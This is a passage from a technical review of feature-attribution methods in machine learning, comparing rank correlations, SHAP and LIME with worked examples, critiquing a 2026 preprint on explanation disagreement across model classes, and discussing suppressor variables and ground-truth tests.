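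They also emphasise stability, which matters for importance scores. A random forest may need over 20 times as many deaths or other events per predictor as logistic regression to perform stably. But according to a 2023 review they cite, 73% of clinical logistic regressions used fewer patients than experts recommend, and coefficients from samples that are too small are unreliable even if they are easy to interpret.

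### Letters about missing ground truth

Since 2024, Takefuji and colleagues have written letters to scientific and medical journals that question importance scores from fitted models in general. Takefuji (2025), in *Reevaluating feature importance in machine learning*, responds to a study in *Water Research* by Maußner and others, who used SHAP to interpret several models. He objects that importance scores have no ground truth, meaning no known correct values to compare them with, and that they carry model-specific biases, which can misrepresent how variables are related. He recommends Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations with p-values instead.

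Oka, Takemura and Takefuji give similar advice for studies of gene activity, except that before computing the rank correlations, the analyst keeps only the genes whose activity varies most and then merges correlated features into groups. The three researchers also cite findings that SHAP's dependence on a reference point can keep its scores from reflecting a model's local behaviour. This is close to the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues proved for complete and linear methods.

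Two of the exchanges concern clinical studies. Atias, Tuttnauer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the records of 29,335 patients under 19 for *Prediction of sustained opioid use in children and adolescents using machine learning*. After a critical letter, Atias and Obolski (2025) published a one-page reply, *Addressing bias in feature importances derived from XGBoost*, in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*. Deschepper, Paiva and Blot (2025) replied to a letter about logistic regression with *Evaluating feature importance biases in logistic regression*, in the *European Journal of Internal Medicine*. The objection therefore applies to logistic regression, the standard simple model, as well as to boosted trees.

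The objection about ground truth is partly right. Nobody knows the true importance of each predictor of opioid use, so no one can check a published ranking against it. But researchers can test a method on simulated data, where they choose the true weights. Cickovic and Serafino did this, and their results support the worry about correlated features. A quantity can also be meaningful when its true value is unknown. The predictive loss that Williamson and colleagues define has a true value in the population, which analysts can only estimate. The same is true of a rank correlation, so neither measure has an advantage here.

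The objection about model-specific bias is stronger, since a Spearman rank correlation doesn't depend on the choice of model. But it measures something much narrower than a feature's importance for prediction.

### Rank correlations on cases with known answers

The letters use Spearman's correlation to relate one feature to the outcome. It is calculated by ranking the patients on each and correlating the two sets of ranks. Kendall's correlation compares the number of patient pairs that the feature and the outcome put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Both measure a monotonic relationship, in which the outcome tends to move in one direction as the feature increases.

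Suppose that a patient's risk is the square of the deviation from normal temperature:

| Deviation | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Rank of deviation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank of risk | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Temperature completely determines the risk, but the Spearman correlation is zero because the falling half of the curve cancels the rising half. Kendall's correlation is also zero, since four pairs are in the same order, four are in opposite orders and two are tied. The result also depends on which patients are in the sample. Without the hottest patient, the Spearman correlation is −0.63, and without the coldest it is 0.63.

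Such curves occur in medicine. In the pneumonia model, risk was low between 36 and 40 °C, somewhat higher below 36 °C and much higher above 40.5 °C. A logistic regression with one slope for temperature would not fit this curve either.

Interactions cause the same failure. In the two-coin example, each coin has zero correlation with the outcome, although the two together determine it. More data would only make the analyst more certain that each correlation is zero. In the pneumonia data, risk rose with age among patients without cancer but fell with age among those with it. The overall correlation between age and death therefore depends partly on what share of patients have cancer.

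A correlation between two variables also ignores all the others. Let the outcome be $x_1 + 0.7x_2 + 0.7x_3$ plus noise, where the features are normally distributed with variance 1. The first is independent of the other two, whose correlation is 0.8. The covariance with the outcome is 1 for $x_1$ and $0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 1.26$ for $x_2$, because the latter includes some of the effect of $x_3$. Spearman's correlation therefore ranks $x_2$ and $x_3$ above $x_1$, although $x_1$ has the largest weight. Merging $x_2$ and $x_3$ into one group, as Oka and colleagues suggest, would avoid counting their shared information twice.

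Grouping is less helpful when a feature has the opposite effect to the one its correlation suggests. Suppose doctors give a useful drug mainly to the sickest patients:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

The drug is associated with fewer deaths in both groups but more deaths overall. Its Spearman correlation with death is 0.17 (p ≈ 0.015), so the recommended test would show a statistically significant association in the misleading direction. A logistic regression that includes severity would give the drug a negative coefficient.

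The p-value doesn't correct any of these problems. It measures how surprising the observed correlation would be if the true one were zero. It doesn't measure whether the correlation is large enough to matter. With 29,335 patients, as in the opioid study, a correlation of only 0.012 would be significant at the 5% level.

### What a simple baseline can reveal

Simple baselines rest on different assumptions, so they fail on different examples:

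| Baseline | U-shaped risk | Two coins | Drug given to sicker patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | Misses it | Misses them | Wrong sign |
| Logistic regression with one slope per feature | Misses it | Misses them | Right sign |
| Additive model with curves | Finds it | Misses them | Right sign |
| Additive model with curves and pair terms | Finds it | Finds them | Right sign |

Getting the right signs in the last column requires a record of each patient's severity. None of these baselines would have revealed that intensive care protected patients in the pneumonia study, because the 46 features didn't include it. A rank correlation would only have confirmed that patients with asthma died less often.

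Comparison with a baseline is still useful because it can show whether a complex model has learned anything the baseline can't represent. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing black boxes should also have to report the accuracy of readable models. A series of baselines is even more informative. In the pneumonia study, replacing logistic regression with curves raised the AUC by 0.011, and adding pairwise interaction terms raised it by another 0.003. Interactions therefore contributed little to accuracy, and a large interaction in another model of these patients would need separate evidence. The gain from curves might have been larger if doctors hadn't already divided age and other measurements into ranges, which let the logistic regression follow curves in steps.

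Analysts can use differences between a baseline's results and a complex model's to find features that need a closer look. A feature with high importance and no rank correlation may have a U-shaped effect or an interaction, which a plot of the data can often confirm. If the sign of a feature's estimated effect changes once the model includes other features, one of them may be the reason, as severity was in the drug example. The importance score may also reflect only noise in the training data.

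This last possibility is clearest in *Do machine learning models really encode cross-cultural lifestyle-health differences*, a reanalysis of students' health in India and Japan. A preliminary analysis that didn't set aside test cases had produced AUCs of 0.92 to 0.98 across several outcomes. On new cases, the AUC for predicting high stress in India was 0.67 for both logistic regression and a random forest, and 0.71 for XGBoost. In Japan, the AUCs for the same three models were 0.57, 0.57 and 0.49, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

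Sleep duration had nevertheless seemed important among the Japanese students. Its Gini importance, which measures how well a tree model's splits on a feature separate the outcomes in the training data, was 0.22 in the reanalysis. Its permutation importance on the test set was −0.004, so shuffling its values did not make the predictions worse. But the Japanese test set had only 14 students, too few to rule out a real link between sleep and stress.

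## Whether models that predict alike also explain alike

A logistic regression and a boosted tree model may assign every patient the same label and still have different feature importances. Whether this can happen depends on how closely the models' predictions match. Models with the same accuracy can disagree about many patients, and even models that agree on every label can assign very different probabilities. If two models have the same output for every possible input, their interventional SHAP values are by definition the same, provided they are computed with the same background data.

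### Identical functions have identical SHAP values

To compute interventional SHAP values, an analyst usually estimates the value function $v(S)$ from a background sample of $m$ other cases, $z_1, \dots, z_m$, which supply the missing values:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} f(x_S, z_{k,\bar S})$$

This formula uses only the model's outputs. Two models that give the same output for every input therefore have the same $v(S)$ for every group of features and the same SHAP values, even if one is a neural network and the other a sum of trees. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) calls this property implementation invariance. So if two models have different exact SHAP values, computed with the same background sample and on the same output scale, they must be different functions.

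Models that agree only on real cases can still get different feature importance values, as the earlier example of $x_1$ and $6x_1 - 5x_2$ showed. But the conditional rule would give those two models the same values, because it averages only over real cases.

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm, can give different scores to models that compute the same function. It needs no background sample. When a tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that took each one. These shares depend on the order of the splits.

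Filom and colleagues show the effect with two trees that compute the same function. The output is 2.03 if $x_2$ is negative. Otherwise it is 1 if $x_1$ is negative and 2 if $x_1$ is positive. One tree splits on $x_2$ first and the other on $x_1$. The features are correlated: both are negative in 33% of cases, only $x_2$ in 1%, only $x_1$ in 27%, and neither in 39%. The average output is 1.74. For the 27% of cases with a negative $x_1$ and a positive $x_2$, their numbers give these scores:

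| Calculation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $x_2$ first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on $x_1$ first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The two trees make identical predictions, but the feature with the larger score differs between them. The trees are also almost equally good by the criteria that training algorithms use to choose a first split, so a slightly different sample could produce either one.

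Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that when features are correlated, path-dependent scores may not converge to the true interventional values, even with unlimited data. They note that XGBoost and LightGBM, two common boosting programs, use the path-dependent version. A tree ensemble and another kind of model can therefore disagree about feature importance solely because of the algorithm used to compute the scores.

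### Equal labels leave room for different functions

Claims that two models predict alike usually refer to yes-or-no labels. Two models give a patient the same label whenever their outputs fall on the same side of a threshold, such as 0.5, so probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count as agreement.

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each equals −1 or 1 with equal probability. A tree computes $4 + 3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_1x_2$. The best linear fit to this function is $4 + 3x_1 + 2x_2$. Each model predicts "yes" when its output is positive.

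| Case | Tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 11 | 9 |
| (1, −1) | 3 | 5 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −1 |

At (1, −1) both models predict "yes". The linear model's SHAP values are 3 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. The tree has the same two terms plus an interaction, which equals −2 here. SHAP splits an interaction equally between its two features, as Liu and colleagues explain, so the tree's values are each 1 lower, at 2 and −3. As a result, $x_1$ has the larger effect in the linear model and $x_2$ has the larger effect in the tree.

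This does not depend on the conflicting labels at (−1, −1). If both formulas start with −3 instead of 4, the labels agree in all four cases and every SHAP value is unchanged, because subtracting the average cancels the constant.

Models can also disagree about feature importance when no features interact. Let $x_1$ take the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, let $x_2$ and $x_3$ each equal −1 or 1 equally often, and let all three be independent. A tree ensemble computes $(x_1^2 - 2) + 4x_2 + x_3$. The best linear fit is $4x_2 + x_3$, which omits $x_1$ because the falling and rising halves of $x_1^2$ cancel out. The two functions have the same sign for all 20 combinations of values.

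When a model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, a feature's SHAP value is the height of its curve above that curve's average. At (2, 1, 1), the ensemble's SHAP values are 2, 4 and 1, and the linear model's are 0, 4 and 1. $x_1$ ranks second in the ensemble and last in the linear model, and the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.5.

### A comparison across 24 datasets

In a March 2026 preprint, Thackshanaramana measured how often this happens with trained models. The study used 24 public datasets from fields such as medicine, finance and physics, with 208 to 45,211 cases and 4 to 856 features. For each dataset and each of three random seeds, Thackshanaramana trained five models with default settings: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost (also a boosting method), a random forest and a logistic regression. The analysis included only the test cases that all five models labeled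 the same way, on average 68.3% of the test cases.

For each remaining case, Thackshanaramana computed the SHAP values of all five models, then the rank correlation between those values for each of the ten pairs of models. The 9,351 cases produced 93,510 comparisons.

| Pair of models | Comparisons | Mean rank correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tree ensembles | 56,106 | 0.676 | 0.245 |
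| Tree ensemble and logistic regression | 37,404 | 0.415 | 0.318 |

Of all pairs, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5, which the study counts as substantial disagreement, and 18.0% had one below 0.3. The three boosting methods agreed best with each other, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.73. The random forest correlated with them at about 0.6, and logistic regression correlated with the four tree ensembles at only 0.40 to 0.43. Five other linear models, with different penalties and error measures, showed the same pattern. The linear models agreed well among themselves, at 0.76 to 0.83, but poorly with the tree ensembles.

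The gap was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. This consistency is better evidence than the large number of comparisons, because all the comparisons for a given dataset and seed come from the same five fitted models.

The preprint's title, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, is stronger than its results support. The reported means and standard deviations imply that whether two models come from different classes accounts for less than a fifth of the variance in how well their explanations agree. A randomly chosen pair of tree models agrees better than a randomly chosen tree-linear pair only about 75% of the time. Agreement also varied widely between datasets. The share of pairs with agreement below 0.5 was 12.3% for a banknote dataset with four features and 61.4% for a text dataset with 856.

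The disagreements often involved the leading features. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of pairs differed in at least one of their top three features, although only 8.0% had none in common. In the COMPAS data, for defendants whom both models rated as high-risk, the leading feature was prior convictions in XGBoost and age in logistic regression.

Thackshanaramana also examines Adult, a table of American census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. Among 200 people to whom XGBoost and logistic regression gave the same label, the two models' top three features differed for 99.5%. XGBoost consistently relied on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied on years of education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find sex among the top features for logistic regression but not for XGBoost.

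The two models may differ here for reasons other than their ability to represent interactions. The relationship column contains values such as "husband" and "wife", which reveal both sex and marital status, so the models could be getting the same information from different columns. The coding of the columns may also matter. XGBoost's three leading features are all categorical, while logistic regression's are numeric or binary. If the analyst replaces categories with arbitrary numbers, a tree can still separate them by repeated splits, but a linear model has to fit a single slope to the numbers. The preprint doesn't report how the categories were coded.

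### Other differences between the compared models

The five models did not predict equally well, with average accuracy of 0.792 for logistic regression and between 0.818 and 0.827 for the tree ensembles. Restricting the comparison to cases with matching labels doesn't make the models equivalent, because an attribution at one case also depends on the model's outputs elsewhere. Thackshanaramana also did not match the models' probabilities. A stronger test would check whether two models' attributions grow more alike as their probabilities do. By the identity argument, the attributions must become the same if the two functions do.

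The study also used TreeSHAP to compute SHAP values for the tree models and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. Every comparison between a tree model and logistic regression therefore involved two SHAP algorithms as well as two model classes, while comparisons between tree models used only TreeSHAP. The study doesn't specify which version of TreeSHAP it used, or whether the SHAP values explain probabilities or log-odds.

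To rule out noise, Thackshanaramana ran each algorithm repeatedly on the same input. The scores didn't vary with TreeSHAP, and their variance with KernelSHAP was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. This is good evidence that random error isn't the main cause of the differences between models. But repeated runs can't detect a systematic difference between the algorithms, such as the one in the example with two identical trees. The study could have avoided KernelSHAP, since the slope-times-distance rule gives exact interventional values for a linear score.

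A smaller test with LIME, which treats every model the same way, gives some idea of how much this could matter. On five datasets, the mean correlation was 0.658 for tree pairs and 0.580 for tree-linear pairs, a gap of 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP on the full set of datasets. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which make different models look more alike. The gap may also be smaller because LIME uses a single algorithm for all models, or because of which datasets were tested.

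Other evidence suggests a gap can remain even when two models use the same algorithm. In Lamens and Bajorath's study of drug molecules, the KernelSHAP scores of two support vector machines agreed more with each other than with those of a neural network. The loss of agreement was smaller than in the 24 datasets, though the data and the type of correlation may not be comparable.

The preprint's rank correlation can miss a change in which feature has the largest effect, because it uses signed SHAP values and so orders features from the one that raised the output most to the one that lowered it most. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, the tree's values at (1, −1) are 2 and −3 and the linear model's are 3 and −2. Both models rank $x_1$ above $x_2$, so the correlation is 1, even though $x_2$ has the larger effect in the tree and $x_1$ has the larger effect in the linear model. Ranking the features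 by absolute value would give a correlation of −1. The 35.4% figure is therefore not the share of cases in which the main reason for a prediction changed.

Rank correlation also weights every position in the list equally, and in the dataset with 856 features, most of the features could be words with scores near zero. Agreement between trees and logistic regression fell to 0.287 for datasets with more than 50 features. Thackshanaramana takes this as a sign that such datasets contain more interactions, but near-ties among unimportant features could produce the same decline.

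Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The accuracies listed for the 24 datasets average 0.90, yet none of the five models has a mean accuracy above 0.83. The test sets for the three seeds should together contain about 61,000 cases. At the average agreement rate, about 40,000 of them would have qualified for the comparison, rather than the reported 9,351. Settling these questions would require an independent replication with published code and case selection.

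### Why two runs of XGBoost agreed perfectly

Thackshanaramana regards a smaller experiment in the preprint as the central result. It compared pairs of models on 20 datasets, keeping the split between training and test cases fixed for each. XGBoost and logistic regression had a mean rank correlation of 0.369, and the correlation was below 0.5 in 61.9% of comparisons. Two XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 in every comparison. Thackshanaramana concludes that the disagreement must come entirely from the model class, not from variation in training.

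With default settings, however, changing XGBoost's seed has no effect. XGBoost can train each tree on a random sample of the rows and columns, but according to its manual, every tree uses all the data by default. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, excluded boosted trees without such sampling from their comparison because the seed had no effect on them.

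If the experiment used the default settings, as the preprint reports for its models, each pair of XGBoost runs trained the same model twice. Identical models have identical explanations, so the correlation had to be 1.000, and we can't use it to judge how much the explanations of two different tree models would differ. The same applies to the two logistic regressions the experiment compared, because logistic regression with the usual penalty has a single best solution.

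The main study has a more useful comparison, between two different tree models, XGBoost and LightGBM, trained on the same cases. Their mean correlation was 0.734, while XGBoost's correlation with logistic regression was 0.425. This gap of about 0.31 is half the 0.63 gap found in the experiment with seeds.

Another option would be to switch on random sampling. Raste and colleagues did this and trained XGBoost with 50 seeds. The gap between the best and worst test errors was 3% of the median on bicycle rentals and 7% on Californian house prices. They didn't compute attributions, but the differing errors mean that the seeds produced different functions.

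### Neural networks disagree with each other

Thackshanaramana also compared neural networks with the other two classes:

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree ensembles | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree ensemble | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural network and tree ensemble | 0.509 | 48.8% |
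| Linear model and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The explanations from two neural networks agreed only slightly more than those from a linear model and a tree ensemble. So when two models' explanations differ, we can't infer that the model class is responsible. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this result complicates the account, and suspects that networks trained from different random starting weights learn different functions that give similar predictions.

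A simulation by Laberge and colleagues shows what such a disagreement can look like. They generated 1,000 cases with four features and the outcome

$$y = -8\cos(x_1 - x_2)\cos(x_1 + x_2) + 1.5x_3 + \text{noise},$$

in which $x_4$ has no role. They trained five neural networks of the same design. The networks' typical errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.62, while the outcome had a standard deviation of 4.91, so all five predicted well. At a point where every feature equals $\pi/2$, four networks gave $x_2$ the largest SHAP value and one gave it to $x_1$. The network that differed from the rest had the second-lowest error.

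The true function can be rewritten as a sum of separate curves, $-4\cos 2x_1 - 4\cos 2x_2 + 1.5x_3$. It treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ identically, and the true interventional value at this point is about 4.54 for each. The reversal was therefore between two features that are actually tied. All five networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, and $x_3$ above the irrelevant $x_4$. Averaging the five rankings would have hidden the tie by placing $x_2$ first.

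### The theorem about interactions

Thackshanaramana offers a theorem to explain why tree ensembles agree better with each other than with linear models. According to the theorem, if the true relationship contains at least one interaction, the gap in agreement stays above some positive number however much data the analyst collects, and the gap is zero only if there are no interactions or the two model classes can represent the same functions. The proof starts from the fact that interactions can affect a tree model's SHAP values but not a linear model's. Thackshanaramana then argues that as the data grow, two tree models with the same labels converge to the same function, so their rank correlation approaches 1, but the interaction reverses some signs or ranks between a tree and a linear model, so their correlation stays below 1.

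Interactions can make the two models rank features differently, as they did at (1, −1). But the theorem's conditions are wrong, because interactions are neither necessary nor sufficient for the rankings to differ. The example with $x_1^2 - 2$ has no interactions, but the tree ensemble and the linear model still rank the features differently. An interaction can also be too weak to change any ranking. If a tree computes $3x_1 + x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$, with features equal to −1 or 1, the interaction changes each SHAP value by only 0.05, and the order of the features matches the linear model's in all four cases.

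The claim that the attributions of two tree models converge has a more basic flaw, because its proof never uses the fact that the models are trees. It infers from matching labels alone that the attributions converge. If this were valid, the attributions of a tree and a linear model with matching labels would also converge, which contradicts the claim that the correlation between them stays below 1.

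The contradiction comes from treating predicted labels and model outputs as the same thing. If the attributions explain labels, models that predict identical labels have identical attributions, whatever the model class. But if the attributions explain probabilities, they can differ between two models that predict the same labels, even when both are tree models.

With enough data and suitable tuning, flexible tree ensembles approach the true probabilities, while a logistic regression approaches the best fit available with one slope per feature. If the true log-odds contain curves or interactions that the regression leaves out, the two functions will remain different however much data is added, and their attributions will often differ as well.

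This reasoning doesn't extend to the gap between trees and neural networks, although Thackshanaramana applies the theorem there too. Both classes can approximate almost any relationship, so in principle they can approach the same function. The theorem makes an exception for this case, so their gap should be zero. The correlation of 0.509 between them more likely reflects limited data, tuning and the training process, all of which an analyst can improve. On the population view, the gap is an estimation error, not a fixed property of the two classes.

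### A score for the reliability of an explanation

Thackshanaramana proposes that analysts check each explanation against several models before giving it to anyone. For a case $x$ and $k$ models that give it the same label, the reliability score is the average rank correlation over all pairs of models:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_i(x), \phi_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the list of SHAP values from model $i$. If the score is above 0.7, the analyst may report the explanation with confidence. Between 0.5 and 0.7, she should call it tentative, and below 0.5 she should not present any one model's explanation as definitive. The calculation is simple, but it requires several trained models, so a bank or hospital with only one can't do it.

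To test the score, Thackshanaramana computed it from four of the five models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed. It agreed in 89.2% of the high-scoring cases and 34.1% of the low-scoring ones. These figures may be too favourable because the test used the same data as the choice of thresholds. Since four of the five models were tree ensembles, most rounds only tested whether three tree ensembles and a logistic regression could predict the explanation of another tree ensemble.

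The mix of models also affects the score. With four trees and one logistic regression, six of the ten pairs contain only trees. If those pairs have a correlation of 0.95 and the other four have 0.35, the score is 0.71. The analyst would report the explanation with confidence even though the logistic regression disagrees substantially with every tree. Adding more tree models would raise the score. Averaging each combination of model classes separately would show the disagreement.

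The preprint's illustration contains an error. It lists one defendant's feature weights from XGBoost and logistic regression and reports their rank correlation as 0.30, but the listed weights give about 0.66. By the study's threshold, a correlation of 0.66 isn't substantial disagreement, although the two models have different leading features.

Even a correctly computed high score measures only agreement. The models of pneumonia deaths all linked asthma to lower risk, but a doctor would not have learned from their agreement that the lower risk depended on intensive care.

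## Whether attributions recover relationships known in advance

Several models can agree on an explanation and all be wrong, so researchers also test attributions against answers they already know. Real datasets rarely come with such answers, and expert judgement is an imperfect substitute. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model may use a real pattern that no expert knows about, and that experts also hold false beliefs. Researchers therefore create cases where they know the answer, by simulating data from a formula, adding a mark to photographs, or building a model as a sum of terms from which they can read each feature's contribution.

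These tests can reveal three kinds of error. A score may misdescribe the model. It may describe the model correctly but mislead the reader about how the feature is associated with the outcome. Or the association may be real, but the reader may mistake it for a causal effect, as with asthma and pneumonia. Tests on a model with known terms can reveal only errors about the model. Tests on simulated data can also reveal errors about the association, as long as the researcher compares each score with the quantity it is meant to estimate.

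### A feature that only removes noise

Some features improve predictions even though they have no relation to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model predicts better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age. Age is a suppressor, a feature that helps only by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

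In the simplest version, the outcome $z$ is 1 or −1 equally often, and $\eta$ is a disturbance unrelated to it. The features are $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the outcome exactly. If $\eta$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best predictors do as follows:

| Features available | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| $x_2$ only | 50% |
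| $x_1$ only | 84% |
| Both | 100% |

The coefficients are 1 and −1, so the two features look equally important, but shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, while shuffling $x_2$ raises it only to 2. Attributions for single cases can look stranger. When $z = 1$ and $\eta = -1$, the features are $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$. Since $x_1$ is at its average, its interventional SHAP value is 0, and $x_2$ receives the full 1. The conditional rule gives each feature one half, because in this case neither feature alone changes the expected outcome.

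Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derive the scores for a more general version, in which the noise in the two features is only partly shared, in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Coefficients, permutation importance and partial dependence plots all give the suppressor some importance whenever the noise is correlated. Wilming and colleagues consider this a mistake because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) applies the same requirement to simulated data and reports that many popular methods perform poorly.

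Whether the suppressor's score is an error depends on the question. The score correctly describes the formula $x_1 - x_2$ and indicates that $x_2$ helps predict the outcome once $x_1$ is known, since accuracy rises from 84% to 100%. But it doesn't show that $x_2$ by itself is associated with the outcome. A doctor would make this mistake if she took a high score for age to mean that the disease is more common in older people.

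Haufe and colleagues even question whether the model "uses" $x_2$ at all. In real cases, a larger disturbance raises both features equally and leaves the output unchanged. But a hospital that stopped recording age would make worse predictions, and in that sense the model does use age. Requiring an association also has the drawback that both coins in the two-coin example would count as unimportant.

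Suppressors matter to auditors as well. A high score for race may mean that a model discriminates, or that it is removing the influence of race from another feature. A common check on attributions would not distinguish the two, because it removes the top-ranked features and measures how far accuracy falls, and methods that highlight suppressors score well on it. Choosing a readable model doesn't help either, because the problem arises here even in a simple linear model.

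One remedy for linear models is to score each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Like a correlation, this measure would miss both coins. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that existing remedies of this kind either don't apply to non-linear models or do poorly on non-linear data. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tries to address these problems. Meanwhile, an analyst can compare a feature's score with its association with the outcome. If the score is high but the feature and outcome are not associated, linearly or otherwise, the feature may be a suppressor or part of an interaction.

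### Models with known contributions

In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested whether attribution methods correctly describe models that are sums of terms. They generated 2,000 formulas with different numbers of features, curves and interactions, and also fitted additive models to real data. When a term contained two features, they compared its value with the sum of the two features' scores, so how a method divided the interaction between them didn't matter.

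They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when the scores have the same signs and proportions as the true contributions, and 1 when the two lists are unrelated. These are some of their results on real data:

| Data | Model | SHAP | LIME | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Sum of curves | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.340 |
| Boston house prices | Sum of neural networks | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.278 |
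| COMPAS | Sum of curves | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS | Sum of neural networks | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.328 |
| FICO loans | Sum of curves | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.795 |
| FICO loans | Sum of neural networks | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits | Image network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.660 |

SHAP was almost exact on the tables. On the generated formulas it was again the best method, but every method's error grew with the number of features and interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer doubt that methods with this weakness can explain ordinary neural networks, which usually contain more interactions than the models they tested.

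The comparison somewhat favours SHAP because LIME's contributions were calculated by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. For the term $x^2$ at $x = 2$, the slope is 4, so this method gives 8, but the true contribution is 4. SHAPR, a conditional version of SHAP, is designed to move credit between correlated features, so it shouldn't be expected to match the terms of the formula, though the researchers were surprised that it did worse than SHAP.

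### Conclusions about data in business research

Many researchers use attributions to learn about the world, not just about a model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that applied SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data, for example that a feature has a positive effect on the outcome because its SHAP values are positive. Another 15% were ambiguous.

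Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features. A weighted sum of the features plus a little noise determined who was approved. Credit score had the largest weight (5), followed by income (3), while marital status had a weight of 0.1. They trained a neural network, which reached an AUC of 0.93, and used SHAP and LIME to explain its predictions for 100 applicants. They then checked whether each method's scores matched the true effects in sign, in the order of the features and in which features ranked highest. SHAP did no better than random numbers on signs and order. LIME did better than SHAP on all three measures.

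SHAP's poor result on signs follows largely from the slope-times-distance rule for linear models. An applicant with a below-average income gets a negative value for income, which is correct, because this income lowered their chance of approval. The test counts the sign as wrong because a higher income raises the chance of approval. For a feature with a symmetric distribution, the test would count the sign as wrong for half of the applicants even if the model and its SHAP values were perfect. Carmichael and Scheirer had already objected to earlier tests that used regression coefficients as the true contributions. The result is still a fair criticism of papers that misread a positive SHAP value as a positive effect.

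Ragodos and colleagues point to the same rule and suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean. This raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. With the corrected values, they examined what else affects recovery:

- **Accuracy.** They compared networks with AUCs of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99. Both SHAP and LIME recovered the true effects better as the AUC rose, but some signs were still wrong at 0.99.
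- **Correlation.** At first, credit score depended on other features, and married applicants were more likely to have a cosigner. Making these features independent raised LIME's average rank correlation by about 0.2. LIME could then usually identify the three most important features, which it had rarely managed before.
- **Complexity.** A network with two hidden units predicted almost as well as one with 100 (AUCs of 0.98 and 0.99), and its explanations were closer to the truth on several measures.

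The effect of correlation is hard to interpret because the definition of a feature's true effect changed too. When one feature influenced another, Ragodos and colleagues counted its total effect, so the true effect of marriage included the benefit of being more likely to have a cosigner. A model with a separate input for the cosigner can correctly attribute that benefit to the cosigner, but this would be scored as an error about marriage.

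Ragodos and colleagues also generated 100 datasets with independent features and a linear rule without noise. With more than 20 features, LIME's signs were right only about half the time. This is more worrying than SHAP's result because LIME, unlike SHAP, estimates slopes. But some datasets had only 100 rows and others had up to 100 features, so some networks may have learned the wrong weights despite accuracies of at least 82%. In the loan data, LIME improved when it used more samples and a wider neighbourhood than its default settings provide.

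The study concludes that attributions can suggest hypotheses about data but can't confirm them. Some of its results are more encouraging. When the features were independent and the networks had AUCs of at least 0.9, LIME always gave the right sign for every feature except cosigner, marital status and sex, whose true weights were 0.25, 0.1 and 0. The study can't show whether the model class matters, because every model was a neural network.

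### Watermarks and brightness

Developers often use attributions to check whether an image model relies on something irrelevant. In a well-known example from 2019, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the model was using it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a highlight depends on what the model has learned.

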